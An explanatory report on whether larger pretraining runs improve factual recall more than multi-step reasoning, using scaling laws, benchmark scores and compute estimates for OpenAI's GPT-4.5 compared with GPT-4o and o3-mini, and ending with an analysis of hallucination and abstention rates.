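# Knowledge and reasoning gains from larger pretraining runs

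## What are pretraining, factual recall and multi-step reasoning?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of its training, in which the model practises prediction on a vast body of text, much of it written by people. A larger pretraining run uses more text, a bigger model or both, and it tends to improve many abilities at once, though perhaps not equally. This report compares two of those abilities, factual recall and multi-step reasoning. Factual recall is answering a factual question from the model's parameters, without search or other tools. Multi-step reasoning is reaching an answer through several steps, where later steps use the results of earlier ones. The idea that larger runs improve recall faster than reasoning drew wide attention in February 2025, when OpenAI released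 GPT-4.5, the product of a much larger pretraining run.

### Next-token prediction and loss

Language models predict tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Their 16 billion words of web text came to 23 billion tokens, or roughly 1.4 per word.

For each position in a text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6 nats, and a probability of 1 gives zero. The program averages the loss over many tokens and adjusts the model slightly to reduce that average. Pretraining repeats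 these steps over billions or trillions of tokens.

The program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In a transformer, the standard design, most of the parameters are in a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a list of numbers, and each layer in turn updates the list using the tokens that came before. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the total number of parameters as 12 × the number of layers × the square of the width, where width is the length of the list. By this estimate, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, has about 1.5 billion parameters.

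A network's shape had surprisingly little effect on its loss. When Kaplan and colleagues held the parameter count roughly fixed, a wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers. But the number of layers also limits how many computations a model can perform one after another before it must output a token, and the average loss barely reflects this difference.

### How loss falls with compute

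A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to the size of the training run. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of text and compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. When compute was allocated optimally, the exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −0.05, or about 0.89. That is a reduction of about 11%, and each further 11% reduction requires another tenfold increase in compute.

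Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with three parts:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the runs. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because many sentences could reasonably continue in several ways. It stays the same regardless of the size of the model or the amount of training text.

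*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such a law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, since different experimental regimes can have different slopes. Extrapolating a curve to a run a hundred times larger assumes that the regime stays the same, which has been a fairly good assumption so far.

Compute itself is easy to estimate. Making one prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, so training costs about six operations per parameter for every token. Hence the approximation

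C = 6ND

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their formula by training a model named Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its pretraining compute was 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP). An older model, Gopher, had four times the parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The approximation gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher, about an eighth below the actual figure of 5.76 × 10²³ that Hoffmann and colleagues report, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

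The two models thus took about the same compute to train, and Chinchilla did clearly better on a wide range of tests. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using a tenfold increase in compute mostly to enlarge the model (5.5 times the parameters, 1.8 times the tokens). The newer fit implies that parameters and tokens should grow by the same factor, a little over three. The resulting rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. Developers now often go far past it deliberately, because a small model trained on much more text takes little compute to run afterwards. A larger pretraining run therefore does not always mean a larger model, and extra parameters may not help the same abilities as extra text.

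### What the loss leaves out

Loss is an average over all the tokens in the text. The next token may depend on grammar, a fact ("The capital of Australia is") or a calculation ("17 × 24 ="). Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) describe loss in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* as, in effect, a weighted combination of everything a model should learn during training.

A large improvement in multi-step calculation can barely change a model's average loss, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the result of a multi-step calculation, that a model gives the right answer a probability of one in a thousand at those tokens, and that its average loss is 2 nats. Perfect mastery of every such calculation would lower the loss on each of those tokens by 6.9 nats, but it would lower the average by only 0.007 nats, about a third of one percent. On the curve that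 Kaplan and colleagues fitted, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The curve would look the same whether that whole reduction came from better grammar, style and facts or calculation improved as well.

Hence the question behind the whole subject: if loss keeps falling predictably, which abilities does the fall buy?

The imitation ceiling is the claim that a model trained to predict human text cannot greatly exceed the ability shown in that text. If the claim is right, further pretraining brings a model closer to the ability of the people who wrote the text, but not far past it.

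### Pretraining and post-training

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as in an exam paper, instead of an answer. Post-training is all the later training that shapes the model's behaviour. It usually includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model using people's preferences between answers.

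Another kind of post-training produces a reasoning model, which writes a chain of thought before its final answer. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that can run to thousands of tokens. Developers train these models mostly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the chains that ended in a correct answer more probable. Other models can also write out intermediate steps when a user asks, but they have had little or no such training.

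OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) treats scaling up pretraining, which it calls unsupervised learning, and scaling up reasoning as separate approaches. The first produced GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and the second produced o1 and o3-mini. GPT-4.5 also went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and OpenAI presented it as a step forward in both pretraining and post-training. Any comparison between released models therefore reflects changes in both stages, not only the size of the pretraining run.

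### One fact or several steps

SimpleQA, a test from OpenAI, includes the question of who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The answer is Michio Sugeno, which nobody can work out by reasoning. A model needs to have the name stored in its parameters from training, in a form it can retrieve. More reasoning might help it recall a half-remembered name but would not make up for a missing one.

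A 2024 American mathematics competition, by comparison, opens with this problem, reproduced in Art of Problem Solving's *2024 AIME I Problems*. Aya walks 9 kilometres each morning and stops at a coffee shop for t minutes. When she walks at s kilometres per hour, the whole outing takes 4 hours, including the stop. At s + 2 kilometres per hour, it takes 2 hours and 24 minutes. How many minutes does the outing take at s + ½ kilometres per hour?

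The coffee stop is the same length on both days, so subtracting one total from the other removes it, which gives 9/s − 9/(s + 2) = 1.6 hours. This simplifies to s(s + 2) = 11.25, and the positive solution is s = 2.5. At that speed the walking takes 3.6 hours, which leaves 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes, for coffee. Aya's new speed is 3 kilometres per hour, so she walks for 3 hours, and the total is 204 minutes. Po-Shen Loh's *2024 AIME I Problem 1* gives the same answer. Each step is easy, but finding the coffee time requires the speed, and finding the speed requires the subtraction, so an error in one step makes the later results wrong.

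Factual recall and multi-step reasoning overlap more than the two examples suggest. The walking problem requires some knowledge, at least that time is distance divided by speed and how to solve a quadratic equation. Writing out steps can also improve recall. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) took statements of fact from the written reasoning of reasoning models and gave them to the original models, from which the reasoning models had been trained. The original models' answers improved even when they had already stored the facts. Reasoning training seems to help partly by improving retrieval of what the model had already stored.

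### Four benchmarks

Much of the evidence on recall and reasoning comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. Four benchmarks come up repeatedly, and each tests a different mix of the two abilities.

SimpleQA tests factual recall with 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. A grading program marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Because models can decline to answer, the score depends on caution as well as knowledge. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* that GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%. But Claude declined 35% of the questions, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and when it did attempt a question, it was right more often (44.5% of the time, against 38.0% for GPT-4o).

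Scores also depend on how the questions were chosen. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. A model that scores 40% has therefore correctly answered 40% of a set chosen to be hard for those models, so its score is a poor measure of the share of all facts it has stored. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the reference answers were wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) later cut the set to 1,000 questions, citing wrong labels, near-duplicates and a lopsided choice of topics.

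GPQA tests graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry with 448 four-option questions, which experts wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who have or are working towards a doctorate in the field get 65% right. Skilled people from outside the field get 34%, even with web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. Guessing gives 25%. Model developers mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the hardest 198 questions. Outsiders may not know which facts to look up, so their low score doesn't prove that the test measures reasoning rather than knowledge.

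The mix of recall and reasoning in GPQA varies by subject. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) suggests that many of the physics problems need several simple mathematical steps, while biology and chemistry may depend more on knowledge. The *GPQA* entry in Inspect Evals, a British government library of evaluations, is labelled "Knowledge". An experiment by Li and colleagues on ten science benchmarks, including GPQA, is more telling. Ordinary models that were given the relevant facts with each question could beat their reasoning-trained counterparts that weren't given them by 10% or more. The facts came from another model's worked solutions, so they probably also revealed some of the reasoning steps. Even so, a higher GPQA score alone is weak evidence of better reasoning.

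AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for strong high-school students set by the Mathematical Association of America. Students have three hours for 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing is very unlikely to work. *MAS-OPD* (2026) describes the version used for language models, which combines the two 2024 papers into 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points. AIME comes closest of the four to a test of reasoning, but knowing the right techniques still helps a lot. For example, the first step in one 2024 problem is to find the smallest prime whose square divides n⁴ + 1 for some whole number n. A solver who knows that any odd prime dividing n⁴ + 1 leaves remainder 1 on division by 8 will try 17 immediately, while other solvers have to discover that theorem or search for the prime.

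SWE-bench tests software engineering by giving a model a code repository and a report of a real fault or request, which the model must resolve by editing the code. The edited code is then run against a set of tests. *SWE-bench* (2023) collected 2,294 of these tasks from 12 popular Python projects. According to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024), some of the original tests were too specific and some task descriptions too vague, so OpenAI and the benchmark's creators produced a cleaned version, SWE-bench Verified. Finding a fault that runs through several files takes multi-step reasoning. Knowing the project also helps, and because these projects are popular and public, their code and documentation may well have been in a model's pretraining data.

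## What did GPT-4.5 gain from its larger pretraining run?

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and called it its largest and most knowledgeable model yet. GPT-4.5 answered far more factual questions correctly than GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model at the time, and it improved on GPT-4o about as much in mathematics. Many people nevertheless concluded that a larger pretraining run adds knowledge and hardly any reasoning. They had compared GPT-4.5's recall with that of GPT-4o, an ordinary model, but its mathematics with that of o3-mini, a small reasoning model that did much better in competition mathematics and cost a fraction as much to use.

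### A large model with a short life

OpenAI described pretraining and reasoning training as two axes of intelligence. It said that pretraining, the axis along which GPT-4.5 advanced, gives a model a more accurate picture of the world and better intuition. The announcement thus already suggested that pretraining mainly adds knowledge, but in an appendix OpenAI also reported "meaningful improvements" over GPT-4o on tests usually associated with reasoning. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, also saw the two axes as connected, saying "You need knowledge to build reasoning on top of" in an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*.

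GPT-4.5 was slow and very expensive. According to *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025), developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o and $15 and $60 for the reasoning model o1. ChatGPT users at first needed the $200-a-month Pro subscription (Fortune, 2025). The price was less unusual by 2023 standards. Interconnects' newsletter article from the launch, *GPT-4.5*, notes that GPT-4 had started at $30 and $60, or double that for the version that accepted longer inputs. Over the next two years, people had become used to paying much less for smaller, faster models.

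OpenAI warned on the day it released GPT-4.5 that it might not keep offering the model through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. In April 2025 it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API, and it did so on 14 July. OpenAI released GPT-5, which probably had a smaller training run, that August, and from then on only Pro subscribers could use GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT entirely on 27 June.

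OpenAI seems to have had doubts about GPT-4.5 from the start. In the model's system card, a report on safety testing, OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model". Interconnects noticed that a revised version of the card omitted the sentence. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, gave one possible reason for OpenAI's lack of enthusiasm. He believes the company found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from its competitor Anthropic. This is an outsider's inference, but it is consistent with how quickly OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5.

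### How much larger was the run?

OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4.5. The closest it has come is a statement in the system card that GPT-4.5 improves on GPT-4's "computational efficiency" by more than ten times. The phrase is odd because a training run can be more efficient without being larger.

In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI staff explaining in a recorded talk that each whole version number stands for a hundredfold increase. The half version from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 is then a tenfold increase, because two tenfold increases make a hundredfold one. But Chen told Kantrowitz that the company's projections count efficiency improvements as well as compute. If the tenfold figure includes better training methods, raw compute grew by less than that. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had early access to the model, wrote that GPT-4.5 had ten times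 GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Outsiders can also estimate the compute from the hardware. Epoch AI puts the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and the length of the run at 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. The two low figures together give

40,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

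and the two high figures give about 5.7 × 10²⁶.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, estimates GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two ways. One applies the formula C = 6ND to reports of 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens. The other uses reports that OpenAI ran 25,000 older A100 chips for three months at 33% of their maximum speed. On these figures, GPT-4.5 used 6 to 29 times as much training compute as GPT-4. Each end of that range combines two extreme assumptions, so the true value is probably nearer the middle.

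An estimate from the model's size comes out lower. GPT-4 was reportedly a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and GPT-4.5 probably was too. Interconnects guesses that GPT-4.5 had 5 to 7 trillion parameters, with about 600 billion active for each token, and twice as much training data as GPT-4. If GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, GPT-4.5 would have needed 6 × (6 × 10¹¹) × (2.6 × 10¹³), or 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is less than five times GPT-4's compute. Interconnects stresses that its numbers are very uncertain. Ten times GPT-4's compute is a sensible round figure, but anything from about five to nearly thirty times would fit what outsiders know.

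The cost is equally uncertain. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses a rough figure of $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training, but a footnote in the article suggests a total only slightly below the roughly $500 million xAI spent on Grok 4.

### The scores

OpenAI published scores for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o3-mini on the same five benchmarks. Four are the tests of recall, science, mathematics and software engineering from the previous section. The fifth, MMMLU, mostly tests knowledge, with multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects in several languages.

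| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% (setting not stated) |
| GPQA | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| MMMLU | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

"High" is the setting at which o3-mini reasons for longest. OpenAI specifies it for every score in the last column except the SimpleQA score, which may come from a different setting. The gap to GPT-4.5 on SimpleQA is 47 points, so the setting hardly matters for this comparison.

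GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both attempted almost every SimpleQA question, so the difference between their scores reflects recall rather than willingness to guess. According to Willison, both models also have the same knowledge cut-off, October 2023, so GPT-4.5 didn't do better because it was trained on more recent text.

### Gains in log-odds

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing these gains. Going from 50% to 59% is usually much easier than going from 90% to 99%, although both add nine points. A common alternative is log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of questions a model answers correctly. A gain of one in log-odds takes a score from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%.

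The scores on the two multiple-choice tests first need a correction for guessing. The formula (p − 0.25)/0.75 estimates the share of questions a model answered correctly without guessing. For GPQA, this reduces GPT-4o's score from 53.6% to 38.1% and GPT-4.5's from 71.4% to 61.9%. The log-odds of those shares are −0.484 and +0.484, so the gain is 0.97. The same calculation gives the following changes for the other tests, along with the changes from GPT-4.5 to o3-mini.

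| Benchmark | GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.5 to o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | +0.99 | −2.25 |
| GPQA | +0.97 | +0.51 |
| AIME 2024 | +1.73 | +2.47 |
| SWE-bench Verified | +0.32 | +0.94 |
| MMMLU | +0.28 | −0.31 |

GPT-4.5's gains over GPT-4o show no sign that the larger run improved knowledge more than reasoning. The largest gain is on AIME, which should have shown one of the smallest if the run had mainly added knowledge. SimpleQA should then have shown the largest, but its gain is about the same as GPQA's. The two small gains are on SWE-bench Verified, which requires a good deal of reasoning, and MMMLU, which mostly doesn't.

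o3-mini is about two and a half units ahead of GPT-4.5 in mathematics but more than two units behind in knowledge recall. This very large contrast reflects the difference between a small model with reasoning training and a big model without it, so we can learn little from it about what the extra pretraining added to GPT-4.5.

OpenAI's results include an exception to this contrast. On SWE-Lancer Diamond, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, GPT-4.5 completed 32.6% of the tasks, GPT-4o 23.3% and o3-mini 10.8%. Reasoning training didn't make o3-mini better at every kind of multi-step task.

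### How much the numbers can bear

The AIME gain is the least certain of the five. GPT-4.5's 36.7% is 11 of the 30 problems, and GPT-4o's 9.3% is slightly fewer than three on average. If the problems were a random sample of all similar problems, a rough 95% interval for the log-odds gain would be 0.3 to 3.2. SimpleQA has more than 4,000 questions, so its interval is only 0.9 to 1.1. GPT-4.5's improvement in mathematics could therefore be smaller or larger than its improvement in recall, though it's unlikely to be zero.

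OpenAI gives a related warning in the system card about its confidence intervals. They account for how much results vary across repeated attempts at each problem, but not for how much results depend on which problems are in the test. The intervals can therefore understate the uncertainty in results on very small problem sets.

Another possibility is contamination, where the training data included the test questions or their answers. This is less likely for pretraining in the case of the 2024 AIME, which took place after the October 2023 cut-off. Post-training may have used later material, however, and OpenAI has not described that data in detail. SWE-bench is more exposed because its tasks come from older, public code. If both models were trained on the same solutions, the larger one might have memorized more of them, in which case some of its apparent gain in engineering would be recall.

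SimpleQA probably exaggerates the gain in recall, because Wei and colleagues selected questions that were hard for OpenAI's earlier models. This lowers GPT-4o's score more than that of a later model that wasn't used to select them. GPT-4.5 would have scored somewhat higher even if it had known no more than GPT-4o and had only made different mistakes. The selection alone can't explain a 24-point gain, but it makes the +0.99 an upper estimate.

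The gains can also be measured, instead of in log-odds, as the share of GPT-4o's failures that GPT-4.5 removed. By this measure SimpleQA gained the most (39%), followed by GPQA (38%) and AIME (30%), with MMMLU (19%) and SWE-bench Verified (11%) again well behind. The order at the top changes with the scale, so we can't be confident that mathematics gained more than recall, but its gain was not small on either scale.

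Point gains on different tests are not directly comparable. If half the questions in a test are easy for both models and the other half are impossible for both, even a substantial improvement in ability would leave the score unchanged. Tests with many questions of medium difficulty are much more sensitive, and AIME and SWE-bench may differ in this respect as well as in subject.

### Other tests of the same model

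OpenAI also tested recall with PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on publicly available facts. According to the system card, GPT-4o answered 28% correctly and GPT-4.5 78%, a gain of 2.2 in log-odds. That is larger than the gain on AIME and more than twice the gain on SimpleQA. Evidently, gains can differ as much between two tests of factual recall as between a recall test and a mathematics test.

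The same table includes o1, which answered 55% of the PersonQA questions correctly. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, without a larger pretraining run. If so, reasoning training alone nearly doubled the score on a recall test, perhaps by helping the model retrieve facts it had already stored.

Independent testing showed a much larger gain in coding than the modest rise on SWE-bench Verified. Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool Aider, ran GPT-4.5 on a benchmark that covers several programming languages. Willison reports that GPT-4.5 scored 45% and GPT-4o 23.1%. The gain in log-odds is 1.0, which is nearly identical to the gain on SimpleQA and three times the gain on SWE-bench Verified. A single coding benchmark is therefore not enough to show how much GPT-4.5 improved at programming.

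Gauthier's results also show how much coding scores depend on things other than size. DeepSeek V3, a much cheaper model that doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 48%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60% with extended thinking turned off, the same as o3-mini. Anthropic told Interconnects that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The comparison isn't perfect, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been trained to reason, even if it wasn't reasoning at length here. Still, good data and post-training appear to have improved these smaller models' coding more than a very large pretraining run improved GPT-4.5's.

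METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5 for seven days before the release. It estimated a time horizon of around 30 minutes, meaning the model completed about half of the tasks that take people that long. The model's results were between those of GPT-4o and o1. Tasks of this length involve many dependent steps, so the finding is further evidence that GPT-4.5 gained in more than knowledge. The experiments were quick, though, and METR ran the model in software it had tuned for o1.

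### The choice of baseline

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 differ in design, data mix and post-training as well as in the size of their pretraining runs. The comparison so far has treated GPT-4o as GPT-4.5 with less pretraining, so it can't isolate the effect of the larger run.

GPT-4o was probably a far smaller model than GPT-4.5. Interconnects mentions rumours that it had as few as 60 billion active parameters, a tenth of its guess for GPT-4.5. The difference in training compute is much less clear. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o used between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Given the hardware-based range for GPT-4.5, it could have used anywhere from 2.5 to 57 times as much. GPT-4.5's gains are impressive for the added compute if the true figure is near the bottom of that range, but rather poor if it is near the top.

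Post-training also complicates the comparison, because developers can experiment much faster with a small model. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o repeatedly since its release in May 2024, and people had used it heavily throughout. It is unclear which update OpenAI compared with GPT-4.5. GPT-4o's PersonQA score comes from the latest public version, but its SimpleQA score of 38.2% is identical to the one Wei and colleagues published in 2024, so OpenAI probably reused an older result.

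OpenAI used data derived from smaller models, possibly including GPT-4o, to train GPT-4.5. According to Interconnects, OpenAI probably also trained the latest GPT-4o on the answers of an unreleased GPT-4.5. If so, GPT-4o would already have some of the gains from the larger run, and comparing the two models would understate those gains.

Tmychow argues that GPT-4.5's improvement over the original GPT-4 of March 2023 was hard to see because many models were released in between. The original GPT-4 may look like a better baseline than those models, since it was also very large for its time and the tenfold figure refers to it. But by tmychow's estimate, models from mid-2024 were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 and performed as well or better. Developers had achieved this with higher-quality data late in pretraining, fine-tuning on synthetic examples and training on preferences between answers.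 By the time GPT-4.5 was released, users had already seen two years of progress from other causes.

However, those same causes also affect the comparison with GPT-4. Tmychow assumes that better methods are equivalent to a fourfold increase in compute each year, or a 16-fold increase over two years. That is more than the tenfold increase in compute itself. On that assumption, GPT-4.5 has about 160 times the effective compute of GPT-4, and better methods account for the larger part of the increase. Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o leaves out much of the progress in methods but adds differences in size and post-training. Neither comparison isolates the effect of more pretraining. Comparing the base models might come closer, but OpenAI has not released them.

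### Was the gain on trend?

Even with a perfect baseline, people could disagree about how much improvement to expect from ten times the compute. Karpathy based his expectations on the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. When GPT-4 was new, he took part in a hackathon to find prompts on which it clearly beat GPT-3.5, and good examples were hard to find. After a few days with GPT-4.5, he felt he was at the same hackathon again. Everything was a little better, he wrote, but "not exactly in ways that are trivial to point to". Willison took this to mean that the improvements were limited for such an increase in compute. It can equally mean that the gains from a tenfold increase had always been this subtle.

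Karpathy also ran an informal poll in which people chose between unlabelled answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. GPT-4o won four of the five rounds. With so few rounds, it would win at least four about 19% of the time even if each model had an equal chance in every round. The poll was mostly about writing, so it did not directly test recall or reasoning. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 in a majority of cases.

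Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, made the most careful case for diminishing returns. He argued that the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had astonished people and that researchers needed entirely new benchmarks to measure what GPT-4 could do. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 seemed to him like a gain of about half the range of one benchmark. Ord also pointed to leaks about disappointment inside OpenAI and to how quickly the company shelved GPT-4.5, its most expensive model.

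Ord didn't think better post-training of the smaller models could excuse GPT-4.5's disappointing results. If GPT-4.5 had received the same post-training, ten times the compute had added little. If it hadn't, OpenAI must have decided that its largest model wasn't worth the effort. Either way, the result would count against very large runs. He reasoned similarly about why OpenAI had not turned GPT-4.5 into a reasoning model. If the resulting model would have been too slow or expensive, that is itself a serious drawback of scaling up.

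The second half of this dilemma is weaker, because a company can neglect a promising model when it is short of time or chips. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was short of both, because the newest post-training methods required many experiments, experiments take longer on a larger model, and Anthropic was ahead in coding. If Epoch AI is right, OpenAI's decision shows that a smaller model was the better investment in 2025, and GPT-4.5 could still have gained as much from its pretraining as it should have. But Ord is still right about cost, because an ability that is too expensive to develop or sell is worth less in practice, regardless of what scaling curves predict.

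There is some evidence that GPT-4.5's gains were on trend. Tmychow took the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released over eight months in 2024, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and fitted a line relating their benchmark scores to their pretraining compute. At ten times GPT-4's compute, the line predicts scores that GPT-4.5 matches or exceeds. The Llama models suit this test because they share much of their design and data, but the line has to be extended well beyond them. The largest was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens using about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and GPT-4.5 used about seven times as much compute. The method also assumes that Meta's techniques hardly improved in those eight months and that OpenAI's post-training was no better than Meta's.

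Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, used a simpler rule of thumb. Across earlier models, ten times the training compute had come with about 10 more points on GPQA and 20 more on MATH, another mathematics benchmark. GPT-4.5 gained 18 points on GPQA and 27 on AIME over GPT-4o, and Sevilla wondered why people were unimpressed. His rule has the same weakness as tmychow's line, since larger models also tended to be newer, with better data and training. Even so, GPT-4.5's benchmark gains were not small by past standards, in science and mathematics as much as in recall.

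Another common argument compares SWE-bench scores. A reply to Ord claimed that GPT-4.5 scored ten times as high as GPT-4 and that this proved pretraining still improved models. SWE-bench scores also depend heavily on the software that lets a model search and edit code, and developers improved that software enormously between 2023 and 2025. The ratio is evidence about pretraining only if both models used the same software.

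A different defence is that the increase in compute was smaller than it seemed. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about trends in AI hardware, suggested that some of the models compared with GPT-4.5 had already used four times GPT-4's compute. He estimated that GPT-4.5 used only three times as much as they did, and a threefold increase has never looked dramatic. This is compatible with Epoch AI's figure that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. But if the relevant increase was only about threefold, GPT-4.5 is weak evidence for Nesov's side as well as against it.

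OpenAI claimed that scaling had not slowed at all. "We are seeing the same returns," Chen told Kantrowitz. He said the company projects each new model's performance from all the earlier ones and that GPT-4.5 matched its projection, but he didn't say which measure the projections used. In the recorded talk, OpenAI's researchers described predicting the loss on text the model has never seen. They favoured the company's internal code because they knew none of it was on the internet. A model can't do well on that code by memorising answers. An on-trend loss there would therefore be good evidence that GPT-4.5 learned more than additional facts, but OpenAI has not published the loss curve.

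Ord said he had no reason to think the loss was off trend, and that his argument concerned how useful a given fall in loss was. He said a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes would keep getting better at predicting its data without getting much more useful. Systems at GPT-4's level, he argued, had already trained on most of the books ever written, so adding more Reddit comments might bring little. One of the speakers in the talk that Lockwood quotes lends this some support, saying that, starting with GPT-4.5, OpenAI was limited by data rather than compute for some kinds of material. However, poorer data would tend to reduce the gains in both recall and reasoning, and it isn't obvious that it would reduce the gains in reasoning more.

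## Did scale itself reduce hallucination and improve tone?

OpenAI also claimed that GPT-4.5 was more natural to talk to and hallucinated less, meaning that it presented fewer plausible but false statements as fact. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) attributes the drop in hallucination to scale, stating that more unsupervised learning "decreases hallucination rates". A model can hallucinate less by knowing more answers or by abstaining, which means declining to answer when it doesn't know. A lower hallucination rate alone therefore doesn't show that the model knows more.

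### Knowing more or guessing less

OpenAI's launch chart gives SimpleQA hallucination rates of 37.1% for GPT-4.5, 61.8% for GPT-4o, 44% for o1 and 80.3% for o3-mini. The announcement doesn't define the rate, but OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), published six months later, treats it as the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. On that definition, the abstention rate is 100% minus the shares of right and wrong answers. The table uses the same calculation for PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people.

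| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0% | 100% |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4.5 | 62.5% | 37.1% | 0.4% | 99% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 83% |
| SimpleQA, o3-mini | 15% | 80.3% | 4.7% | 94% |
| PersonQA, GPT-4o | 28% | 52% | 20% | 72% |
| PersonQA, GPT-4.5 | 78% | 19% | 3% | 86% |
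| PersonQA, o1 | 55% | 20% | 25% | 44% |

If a is the share of questions a model gets right and g is the figure in the last column, then

hallucination rate = (1 − a) × g

A model can lower its hallucination rate by recalling more answers or by guessing less, though the two are not perfectly separate because some guesses are right by luck. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.5's hallucination rate was 24.7 points lower than GPT-4o's. If GPT-4.5 had guessed as readily as GPT-4o, its better recall alone would have lowered the rate by 24.3 points, to 37.5%. The other 0.4 points came from abstaining more often.

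Even that 0.4 may not be real. Wei and colleagues had graded GPT-4o's answers as 38.2% correct, 60.8% incorrect and 1.0% not attempted. The 61.8% in the launch chart equals the sum of the last two, so OpenAI may have counted GPT-4o's abstentions as hallucinations. On the original figures, GPT-4.5 abstained slightly less often than GPT-4o, and better recall explains the whole improvement.

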